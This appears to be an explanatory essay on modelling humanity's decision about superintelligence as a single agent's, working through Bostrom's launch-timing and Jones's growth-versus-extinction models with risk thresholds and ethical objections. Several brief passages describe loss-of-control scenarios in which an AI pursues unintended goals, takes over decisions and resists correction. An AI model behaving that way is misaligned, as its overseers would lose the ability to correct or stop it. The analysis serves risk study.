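# Can humanity's decisions about advanced AI risk be modelled as those of a single agent?

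## What it means to treat a society as one decision-maker

A single-agent model describes a group of people as if the group had one set of beliefs, one ranking of outcomes and one choice to make. Economists build such models to compare policies that affect a whole population. Writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often use one too, usually without naming it. They ask how much risk "we" should accept, or what "humanity" should do, and then reason as though one person were deciding.

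The decision concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at any given time. Companies can keep developing them at the present pace, or companies and governments can slow, pause or ban the work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns against building superintelligence with current methods, described it as the field's goal. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom expects cures for all diseases and therapies that reverse ageing if it goes well. If it goes badly, it could kill everyone, including people who have never used AI.

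No single person or group makes all of humanity's decisions about advanced AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that leaders of frontier companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while President Trump has pushed back because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Trump's reasoning treats the United States as the decision-maker and China as its rival, whereas talking about humanity's choice treats both countries as parts of one agent.

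### What an agent needs

Decision theory, the formal study of choice, builds an agent out of a few parts. The agent has options. Each option can lead to several outcomes, each with a probability, and the agent attaches a number, its utility, to every outcome. Naudé (2022), in *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, writes an option as a lottery over outcomes C₁ to Cₖ, with probabilities p₁ to pₖ that add up to 1. The expected utility of the option is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

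EU = p₁U(C₁) + p₂U(C₂) + … + pₖU(Cₖ)

The agent picks the option with the highest total.

The utilities come from how the agent ranks lotteries. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent whose ranking meets a few conditions behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. Naudé lists the conditions as completeness, transitivity and continuity, and standard statements of the theorem add independence.

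- **Completeness:** of any two options, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good.
- **Transitivity:** an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An agent that preferred C to A instead would pay a little for each swap and end up where it began, only poorer.
- **Continuity:** for any outcome between the best and the worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good.
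- **Independence:** the order of two options stays the same when the agent mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third option.

Philosophers dispute whether a rational agent's preferences must be complete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality constrains only the judgements an agent has, and does not require it to have one about everything. Most decision theorists ask only that the agent could fill the gaps in its ranking without breaking conditions such as transitivity. This matters more for a society than for a person. Most people have never compared a world without superintelligence to a gamble on extinction, so a complete ranking for "humanity" contains many judgements that somebody else supplied.

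Models of AI risk often reduce the decision to a launch, a single event at which superintelligence goes into use. Bostrom grants that there may be no such moment, but uses one because it makes the trade-offs easier to see. The catastrophe probability is the chance that the launch kills everyone.

Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 0 to extinction and 100 to a successful launch of superintelligence. (All the numbers are invented.) Launching now carries a 15% chance of extinction. Launching after slower development carries a 10% chance, but the benefits arrive later and are worth 97. The agent can also decide never to launch, and two agents who agree on everything else might value that option differently. An eager agent values a world without superintelligence at 60, while a contented agent values it at 90.

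| Option | Calculation | Eager agent | Contented agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.85 × 100 | 85 | 85 |
| Launch after slower development | 0.90 × 97 | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| Never launch | no gamble | 60 | 90 |

The eager agent slows down and then launches. The contented agent never launches.

The utility of 60 means that the eager agent finds a world without superintelligence exactly as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of a successful launch and a 40% chance of extinction. When the alternative is never to launch, its risk threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe it would accept, is therefore 1 − 60/100, or 40%. The contented agent's threshold is 1 − 90/100, or 10%. The utilities determine both thresholds, so anyone who calculates what risk humanity should run must first say whose utilities they are using.

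### Who counts

Naudé points out that the textbook agent counts only what happens to itself, and that costs to others need a separate term in the formula. A company deciding whether to launch an advanced AI system likewise counts its own losses, but it counts the deaths of strangers only if it chooses to. A large part of the appeal of treating humanity as the agent is that the calculation then includes everyone alive.

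It is harder to decide whether to count people who are not yet born, because the choice may determine whether they ever exist. The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever is chosen, so the loss from extinction is the rest of the lives of roughly eight billion people. The impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on the choice, so the loss includes the lives of every later generation that would have existed.

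The two views differ most over delay. If a fifty-year pause made launch much safer, most of today's adults would still die before they saw any benefit, which counts heavily against the pause on the person-affecting view. On the impersonal view, those deaths matter too, but so do all the generations that a safer launch makes more likely. Bostrom calculates from the person-affecting view. In a preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he set the impersonal analysis aside and that an all-things-considered judgement would need to include other factors too.

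Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) had earlier named both concerns in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They wanted progress to reach its full potential eventually, and to come soon enough for people now alive to enjoy some of it. They wrote that how much weight each concern deserves depends on an actor's values. Modelling humanity as one agent requires choosing a single weighting for everybody.

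### How likely extinction is

The formula also needs a probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives three readings of probability: an agent's own confidence, an objective chance, or the degree of belief that the evidence warrants. Anyone can work out the chances on a roulette wheel, but nobody has ever launched a superintelligence, so there are no past launches to count, and experts offer their own confidence instead.

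Their main worry is loss of control, in which a system more capable than its makers pursues goals they did not intend, and they cannot stop it. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton mentions engineered viruses and cyberattacks among the means such a system might use.

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk (2026), who reports these figures in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to 241 AI models. Their answers varied far less, with a median of 10% and a middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk suspects that the models mostly reproduce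 an average of what people have written, and warns that their answers may suggest a consensus that humans do not have.

Individual estimates of AI risk range from 0% for Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of Scher's institute, according to a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI and used in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026). In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (September 2026), Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* adds that this is his personal view and that he considers the risk from current models low. A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives estimates of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly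 of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

These people are often answering different questions. PauseAI lists Hinton at about 50%, but the International Business Times quotes him calling 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate". The deadline may explain the gap, or he may have changed his mind. Williams's 70% applies only if the world chooses not to slow down, and that condition matters more for a decision than Hinton's deadline does.

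At the low end, Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, describes the catastrophe in the institute's question as the death of at least 10% of the world's population. Extinction would count as such a catastrophe, so a consistent forecaster must give extinction an equal or lower probability.

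The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* rejects these figures because none of them comes from a validated method. Hinton partly agrees, saying, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet surveyed 50 Nordic researchers and experts. According to Omni's summary, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, one group said that too little is known to make an estimate, while three mathematics professors gave 60 to 80%.

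The formula needs a single probability of catastrophe, so a society with hundreds of estimates has to choose one figure. Using the median instead of the mean can change the decision, even when the estimates are the same. For example, the contented agent's threshold is 10%. If we treat the 2023 survey answers as catastrophe probabilities for the sake of argument, the researchers' median is 5%, which gives launching a value of 95, compared with 90 for never launching. Their mean is 16.2%, which reduces the value of launching to 83.8 and makes never launching the better choice.

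### Three claims in "humanity decides"

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient weighing risky surgery. A patient makes the choice, lives or dies by the result, and has the right to consent. Those roles belong to one person, so nobody needs to separate them. With humanity they can belong to different people, and the statement that "humanity decides" may then make any of three claims:

- **Descriptive:** the collective behaves like one agent.
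- **Evaluative:** others should judge the collective's choice as if one agent had made it.
- **Authorising:** somebody may act in the collective's name.

A secure dictatorship can satisfy only the descriptive claim. If a dictator forces a minority to work in dangerous mines and spends the proceeds on everyone else, the policy may be as coherent as any individual's plan, with stable aims and accurate beliefs. But the miners never authorised it, and it doesn't make sense to judge it like one person's sacrifice for a later benefit, because the miners suffer and other people benefit.

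In overfishing, the evaluative claim can hold without the other two. When boats from a dozen countries fish the same stock until it collapses, they are not acting as one agent, and nobody has a mandate to speak for them all. It is still fair to say that a single owner of the stock would have caught less, and that every crew would have been better off.

A group can give someone authority to decide for it without otherwise resembling a single decision-maker. Suppose the residents of a block of flats elect a chair to sign the heating contract. The chair may sign for all of them even though their votes over the years contradict one another and so give no consistent ranking. But a contract that saves the most money overall by leaving the top floor cold would wrong the people who live there, even though a single owner of the whole building might sensibly have accepted it.

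Writing on AI risk moves easily between these claims. A forum post, *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, makes the evaluative claim that a risk of a few percent could be "a rational gamble for humanity". It does not predict that the world will behave as one rational agent would, since according to the post, selfish actors will take riskier gambles. Growiec and Prettner ask what a benevolent planner would choose on behalf of humankind, but they describe the AI race as a situation in which credible coordination is impossible. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert says that slowing companies and countries could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

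Anyone who takes a risk on behalf of a society has to justify their authority to take it, as well as the risk itself. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused AI companies of gambling with humanity's future. Showing that the odds are good would answer only part of that complaint, because a stranger who stakes someone else's savings on a good bet has still taken the savings. The essay on unreliable probabilities argues that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and uses this principle against costly restrictions on AI. A critic of the companies could use the same principle to ask who may expose people to a risk of death because of a controversial belief that the risk is small.

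### The models and the test

An analysis can do without a single agent. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn note that states, firms and individuals have different commitments. They look for policy changes that many moral standards would support, and decline to argue for any one standard or procedure for social choice. That approach can favour more safety research without settling how much risk is too much. Setting a threshold for acceptable risk requires a more definite model, and there are several ways to build one.

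The most familiar way to treat a society as one decision-maker is to imagine a social planner who controls the whole society's choice and maximises a stated measure of its welfare. Bostrom's planner adds up the interests of people now alive. Economists have modelled planners who weigh economic growth and future generations against the chance of extinction.

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's actual preferences, beliefs or votes into one collective result. Some rules merge everyone's values and probability estimates into a single set, which then goes into the expected-utility formula. Voting counts people's choices without merging their values or estimates. Opinion polls and theories of consent are instead about whether the people who would bear the risk accept it.

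Another model treats humanity as one organism with a very long life, for which the death of an individual resembles the loss of a cell. Biologists call a group of organisms a superorganism when it is so integrated that it functions as one, as an ant colony does. Firms and states are more plausibly group agents, meaning organised groups that themselves form beliefs and aims and act on them with reasonable consistency. But each firm or state decides only for itself, and their combined decisions may lead to an outcome that none of them would have chosen.

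Three questions apply to every model. The first is whose interests and beliefs it includes, and how much weight each gets. The second is whether it produces a threshold, a winning option or a prediction. The third is whether that output allows the risk of continuing to develop AI as companies do now. If it does, a descriptive model predicts that the collective will go ahead, and an evaluative model recommends going ahead. Establishing permission to go ahead also requires showing who may act in everyone's name.

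## A planner who adds up the interests of people now alive

Bostrom's social planner maximises welfare, measured as the average remaining life expectancy of everyone now alive. Bostrom later adjusts this measure for quality of life. He grants that nobody has full control over when superintelligence arrives, but he uses his models to work out what somebody with that control should do.

The operation in his surgery comparison is a heart bypass. A patient with advanced coronary artery disease has no safe option. This differs from Russian roulette, to which other writers had likened building superintelligence, because a player who puts the gun down is safe. Without surgery, the patient's risk of dying on any one day is small, but it accumulates. Surgery carries a much larger risk all at once but, if it succeeds, gives the patient many healthier years. The patient might also wait for a better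 surgeon while the disease gets worse. For humanity, the disease stands for ageing and everything else that kills people now, which together cause about 170,000 deaths a day.

The comparison depends on the person-affecting view. Ageing is fatal to each person alive, but humanity has outlived every earlier generation and could outlive this one. Someone who cares mainly about the survival of the species could reply that the patient isn't dying. Bostrom mentions other threats to humanity that superintelligence might reduce, but the disease in his basic calculation is ordinary mortality.

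### Launching now or never

In the simplest model, the planner either launches immediately or never launches. The model starts from the hazard rate, here the chance per year that a person dies. If this rate stays constant at m, a person can expect to live another 1/m years.

Bostrom estimates the hazard rate before launch, m₀, by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73 years. He rounds the result to 40 years, which gives an m₀ of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. He assumes that after a successful launch, rejuvenation medicine would hold everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. The rate after launch, m₁, is then 1/1,400, and people can expect to live another 1,400 years.

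Let x be the catastrophe probability. A launch then gives an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is an improvement if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

At a risk of exactly 97%, the average person could expect 42 years with the launch and 40 without it.

The general rule adds a weight for the quality of life before launch, q₀, and after it, q₁. A life of quality q and hazard rate m is worth q/m, so launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if (1 − x)q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀. Rearranging gives the risk threshold:

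x < 1 − (q₀ · m₁)/(q₁ · m₀)

If life after launch were ten times as good as life now, the threshold would rise only from 97.1% to 99.7%, because the extra centuries already make it so high. Quality matters far more when the gain in years is small. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%, with no change in quality, and 93% if life became ten times as good.

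Death is the worst possible outcome in this model. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence, one with goals its makers did not intend, might leave some or all people alive, and he concludes that the highest tolerable probability of misalignment could plausibly be 100%. Several readers of the online version thought the possibility of survival was a reason to tolerate less risk, because survivors could end up in permanent servitude to the system or to the few people who control it. A patient who feared waking from surgery into something worse than death would accept less risk than the rule allows.

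### How long to wait

A patient can also wait for a safer operation. To model waiting, Bostrom assumes that launching today carries a risk p₀ and that safety research removes a fixed fraction of the remaining risk each year. If the fraction is g, the continuous rate of decline is r = −ln(1 − g), and the risk after t years is p₀e^(−rt). Life expectancy with a launch at time t is then

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) · (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) · 1/m₁

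The first term is the years that people can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving until then, the chance that the launch goes well, and the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay:

t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the planner launches immediately.

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and m₀ + r is 0.1304. The difference m₀ − m₁ is 0.0243. With an initial risk of 20%, the bracket is 1.07 and its logarithm is about 0.07. Dividing by r gives a delay of 0.67 years, or eight months. With an initial risk of 50%, the bracket is 2.68 and the delay is 9.4 years.

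In both cases the planner launches when the risk has fallen to the same level, (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which is 18.6%. The planner compares what another year of waiting would gain and lose. When the risk is 50%, a year of research lowers it by 5 percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people die, half of whom would have survived an immediate launch, so the loss is about 1.25 points and waiting is clearly better. When the risk is 5%, the gain is only half a point and the loss is 2.4. The gain and loss are nearly equal when the risk is 20%, at about 2 points each.

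The 97% threshold therefore applies only if the alternative is never to launch. A planner who can wait, and who expects steady progress of 10% a year, accepts a risk of at most 18.6%. Many published estimates are still below that. If the median and mean from the 2023 survey of AI researchers are again treated as catastrophe probabilities, both are low enough for this planner to launch as soon as possible.

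The threshold also depends heavily on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. If research halves the risk every year, the planner waits until it is about 3%. If research reduces it by only 1% a year, the planner launches at any risk below 69%, since waiting would achieve little and people would die in the meantime. So the planner accepts more danger when the prospects for reducing it are worse. A patient might reasonably do the same if no better surgeon were coming, but a company could use this reasoning to justify a more dangerous launch by pointing to its own poor record on safety. Nobody has measured the rate at which research reduces the risk, r, and it is hard to see how anyone could before a superintelligence exists.

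### Discounting and diminishing returns

So far the calculation has counted a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. A discount rate of 3% gives later years progressively less weight. The expected 1,400 years shrink to the equivalent of about 33, and the 40 years without superintelligence shrink to about 18. The ratio between them falls from 35 to less than 2, which lowers the threshold for launching now instead of never from 97% to 44%.

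Diminishing returns have a smaller effect. Bostrom expects that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He represents this caution by valuing x years in proportion to x^0.74, with the exponent taken from health economics. Without discounting, this lowers the threshold only to 93%. A planner with this exponent would refuse a coin flip between 80 years of life and immediate death, but would accept one offering anything over 102 years, which many cautious people would presumably also refuse. Health economics deals with lives of ordinary length, so applying the exponent to 1,400 years is a long extrapolation.

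The best delays change less than the thresholds do. The table gives Bostrom's results when research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| Assumptions | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life, no discounting | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | No delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | No delay | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
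| The same, with diminishing returns | No delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting normally lengthens the delay because it reduces the present value of life after launch. But if life after launch is good enough, a higher discount rate shortens the delay, because an impatient planner wants that life to start sooner. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, even an infinitely good life after launch would justify launching immediately only if the risk were below 34%. Above that, waiting raises the chance of a successful launch faster than death and impatience reduce its value.

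### Where to put the pause

Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Before the advanced system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Afterwards they can test the system itself under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom therefore divides the timeline into a phase that lasts until the system is ready to deploy and a deliberate pause before deployment. He assumes that the pause begins with some weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, followed by about a year of fast progress, several slower years, and then very little progress.

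Under these assumptions, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. If the planner can also change the length of the first phase, it should often shorten that phase so that researchers reach the productive period sooner. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This reasoning supports fast development today only if somebody can stop at the end. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is currently only a few months ahead, which limits how long it could pause alone.

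In a further version, the planner doesn't know how dangerous the finished system is. Its initial risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. Each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, the planner runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a date in advance. But Bostrom says that such tests usually can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. The launch threshold in the steady-progress example above was 18.6%, so a planner relying on these tests would often not know whether the system's risk was above or below it.

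Medical advances made without superintelligence could change the answer. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, they would lose less by waiting 50 years than they now lose by waiting ten. Some readers objected that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. The objection is reasonable because his main results assume that superintelligence is the only treatment available.

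### One patient made from eight billion people

The planner treats everyone as one average person, which distorts the calculation, quite apart from any question of fairness. A hazard rate of 2.5% means that about 200 million of the world's eight billion people die each year. The actual number is 62 million (170,000 a day), or 0.8%. The model gets the average remaining lifespan roughly right by spreading deaths evenly over time, when most of them will come decades from now. It therefore exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. If the true rate of 0.8% lasted throughout, the best delay at an initial risk of 20% would be 11 years instead of eight months. The death rate would rise as today's population aged, so the correct delay is somewhat shorter than 11 years, but still years long.

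The average also conceals disagreements. Applying the same formula to three people with different life expectancies, again with research removing 10% of the risk each year, gives three different answers:

| Expected years left without superintelligence | Launches immediately if risk is below | Best delay at 20% risk | Best delay at 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | None | 4 months |
| 40 | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
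| 60 | 13% | 4 years | 12.7 years |

Suppose the initial risk is 50% and the planner chooses the average person's delay of 9.4 years. An immediate launch would give everyone a 50% chance of surviving it. The delay raises that chance to 70% for a person with 60 years left and lowers it to 32% for a person with ten, who will probably die before the launch. Weighing the gain against the loss would make sense if these were two possible futures for one patient, but they belong to two different people, and the older one gets nothing in return for the loss.

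People's interests conflict less when the only alternative is never to launch. Without discounting, the person with 60 years left gains from launching at any risk below 96%, and the person with ten years left at any risk below 99%, so both would take most of the gambles that the planner would. With a 3% discount rate, their thresholds fall to 34% for the younger person and 76% for the older. The planner's threshold is then 44%, so at a risk of 40% the planner would launch against the younger person's interests.

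All these figures assume that everyone receives the treatment. If a successful launch gave 1,400 years to half the population and left the other half with 40, the average would be 720 years, and the planner would still accept a risk of up to 94%. The excluded half would face the same chance of death for no benefit.

Bostrom writes that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He also describes a problem that arises because a population changes during a delay, whereas a patient who postpones an operation remains the same person. If the people who control deployment always come from a group young and healthy enough to favour waiting for decades, each new cohort may find reasons to wait again.

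John Rawls made the classic objection to this kind of planning, known as the objection from the separateness of persons, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that utilitarianism extends to a whole society the principle by which one person accepts a loss now for a larger gain later. It relies on the idea of an impartial spectator who identifies with everyone's desires and then does what is best on balance. Rawls objected that this treats many people as though they were one and ignores that each of them has only one life to lead.

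Utilitarians reply that they accept that people are separate, and that they add up interests because everyone's interests matter equally, which requires no belief in a collective patient. Derek Parfit went further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he suggested that the unity of a single life is less deep than people suppose, so the boundary between lives matters less morally. Utilitarians can also point out that somebody loses whichever date the planner picks. Launching immediately exposes the young to a risk that waiting would have reduced, while a long pause leaves the old to die. Rawls's objection doesn't determine which date to pick, but it does show that the planner owes the losers a better explanation than a favourable average.

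One explanation is that the policy helps those who most need help. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the sick, the poor and the old shortens the best delay, because they tend to benefit from an earlier launch. He considers the objection that old people have already had their share of life, so that years beyond about 70 add little. If that were right, the best delay would be significantly longer, because the old would have little to gain from an early launch and the young could lose decades. He rejects the objection, arguing that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because they now come with illness and loneliness. He adds that patients still value those years. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in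 exchange for excellent health.

He ranks people by how they would fare if nobody launched. A planner could instead give priority to those whose lives actually turn out worst. That would favour caution, because those people would include a ten-year-old killed by a failed launch.

### If the probability is a share of the population

In a footnote, Bostrom says the catastrophe probability can instead represent the expected fraction of the population that dies at launch. A reader of the online version considered a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the other 3% another 1,400 years each. The average is again 42 years, so the rule that favours a 97% chance of extinction also favours this launch. The reader thought nearly everyone would find the second deal reprehensible.

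The reader then argued that the first deal, a 97% chance of extinction, is worse than the certain killing of 97% of humanity, because the surviving 3% could have descendants. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should therefore prefer the killing to the gamble, and anyone who rejects the killing should also reject the gamble.

Bostrom replied that the model shows only that, on its stated assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to 97%. It was never meant to show that such a risk is acceptable. The model leaves out distribution and diminishing returns, which is why he went on to build more complicated ones. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the two had the same expected results. A random draw would give everyone the same chance but produce radically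 unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians object to.

His first reply is right about what the mathematics can establish, but the paper is less careful. Bostrom headed his table of these thresholds "Acceptable AI-risk" and in the abstract called high catastrophe probabilities "often worth accepting", though he says in the conclusion that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. The distinction between killing and allowing progress also weakens once somebody knows the odds and decides to launch, because launching is an action.

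The reader accepted the point about unequal outcomes but still held that the objection also applies to the later models. For instance, with an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, the planner launches when the risk is still 32%, which on the alternative reading means choosing the best date to kill about a third of humanity.

### What the patient wants

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom's analysis mostly leaves out people's actual preferences. Bostrom counts how long and how well people live, and assumes they want as much of that as possible. Haggstrom guesses that the average person would not accept a 95% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, or 20%, or even 1%, for the prospect of living to 1,000. A defender of the model could say that people are confused about their own interests and would accept the gamble if they thought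 clearly. Haggstrom calls that paternalism, and he also criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent.

Bostrom does consider people's concern for others now alive. An old person might accept a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, but the grandchild might accept an earlier one for the sake of the grandparent, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out. Concern for people who don't exist yet isn't offset in this way, and the model excludes it.

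Even a modest concern for later generations would make a large difference. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, and people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for those generations, the planner could wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 18.6%. Life expectancy changes slowly around the date that is best for people now alive, so a planner who counts only their interests gains them little by launching about ten years earlier, while tripling the risk of extinction.

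In the discussion of the paper, Bostrom said that the person-affecting view may be one component of a more plausible position, and that he does not claim the view is correct. He also said that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from someone else's analysis of the trade-offs. On that account, his planner offers advice and claims no authority to act.

Some critics found this view too narrow for public policy. Bostrom answered that governments use an even narrower one, since they usually give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now and care relatively little about living people in other countries. One critic replied that governments plan decades ahead on climate change and manage nuclear waste for centuries, and that almost any politician would regard the end of humanity as a disaster even if everyone now alive died content. Bostrom thought government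 spending suggested otherwise, because far more goes to present citizens than to their descendants, who also inherit the debts.

He may be right about how governments behave, but that doesn't show whose interests they ought to count. Counting fewer people's interests also wouldn't necessarily favour an earlier launch. People in rich countries can expect to live longer on average and have more to lose, so by Bostrom's own reasoning, a planner who counted only them would wait longer than one who counted everybody.

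## A planner who weighs economic growth and future generations

Bostrom's planner values superintelligence for the years of life it might add. Economists usually have their planner judge welfare based on consumption, or what people spend on goods and services. Advanced AI could make everyone far richer, and the planner has to decide how large a risk of extinction to accept in exchange.

### Growth against extinction

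Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year, five times the long-run American growth rate, and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year that it runs. Jones, a Stanford economist whose article appeared in a journal in 2024, calls his risk figures "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works. The planner chooses the number of years, T, to run the AI. If humanity survives, people keep the level of consumption they have reached. With annual growth g, annual risk δ and starting consumption c₀, expected welfare is proportional to

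e^(−δT) · u(c₀e^(gT))

The first factor is the chance of surviving T years, and the second is the utility of consumption at the end of them. Death has a utility of 0.

Another year of AI makes everyone richer by g but puts everything they have at risk with probability δ. To compare the two, Jones works out what a year of life is worth in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (c · u′(c))

Here u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. The planner keeps the AI running while v is below g/δ. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 by standard estimates, and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is now about 6. Since g/δ is 10, the planner starts the AI and stops it once v reaches 10.

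As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and each extra dollar matters less. How fast it rises depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value.

| Curvature (γ) | Years the AI runs | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, which is already below 6, so the planner does not start the AI at any of these curvatures. With γ at 1, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction when the annual risk is 1%, but accepts none when it is 2%.

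### One gamble, two verdicts

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Utility is then unbounded, which means that enough consumption can push it past any level. When γ is above 1, utility is bounded: it approaches a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed. If c = 1 stands for average American consumption today, Jones's figures give these two formulas:

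- **Unbounded (γ = 1):** u(c) = 6 + ln c
- **Bounded (γ = 2):** u(c) = 7 − 1/c

The unbounded and bounded utility functions both give life today a utility of 6 and put the same value on a small pay rise, but the bounded one puts much less value on enormous gains. Suppose launching an advanced AI would multiply everyone's consumption by 100 but carries a 20% chance of extinction, which has a utility of 0. With unbounded utility, launching is worth 0.8 × (6 + ln 100), or about 8.5, so the planner launches. With bounded utility, it is worth 0.8 × (7 − 0.01), or about 5.6. This is less than today's utility of 6, so the planner refuses.

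For this gamble, the unbounded planner's risk threshold is 43% and the bounded planner's is 14%. If the launch multiplied consumption by a million, the unbounded planner's threshold would rise to 70%. The bounded planner's would stay at 14%, because no outcome can be worth more than 7 to that planner, and 1 − 6/7 is about 14%. For infinite consumption, the unbounded planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this "unappealing" and notes that economists mostly assume a γ above 1. Estimates from individual behaviour mostly support that assumption, but nobody has ever had to weigh a risk of extinction against a hundredfold rise in income.

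### If AI also makes people live longer

Jones's second model replaces the annual risk with a single risk at launch. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate either stays the same or halves. The table gives the planner's risk thresholds.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
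|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

In this model, when γ is 2, infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7%, half the 14% in the earlier example. People who refuse AI still get richer at 2% a year, and that growth eventually brings them close to the ceiling on utility anyway.

Halving the death rate has a much larger effect, because the ceiling on consumption doesn't limit the value of a longer life. Jones's planner discounts the future by 1% a year, after allowing for births, and the death rate adds another 1%. A constant benefit is therefore worth 50 times its annual value (1/0.02). Halving the death rate raises this to about 67 times (1/0.015), and a 25% chance of losing everything would exactly cancel the gain. Most of the 29% threshold comes from this gain. Bostrom's planner tolerates a risk of up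 to 97% for the same reason, but in that case the gain in lifespan is far larger.

Jones acknowledges that many people consider a 10% chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which could justify lower thresholds than his planner's.

### A much stricter planner

Growiec and Prettner consider what happens if AI takes over the world's most important decisions. They multiply the probabilities of four events: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start (p₃), and that, if they don't, it later goes wrong and resists correction (p₄). The probability of doom is

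p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each probability is 50%, the total is 19%.

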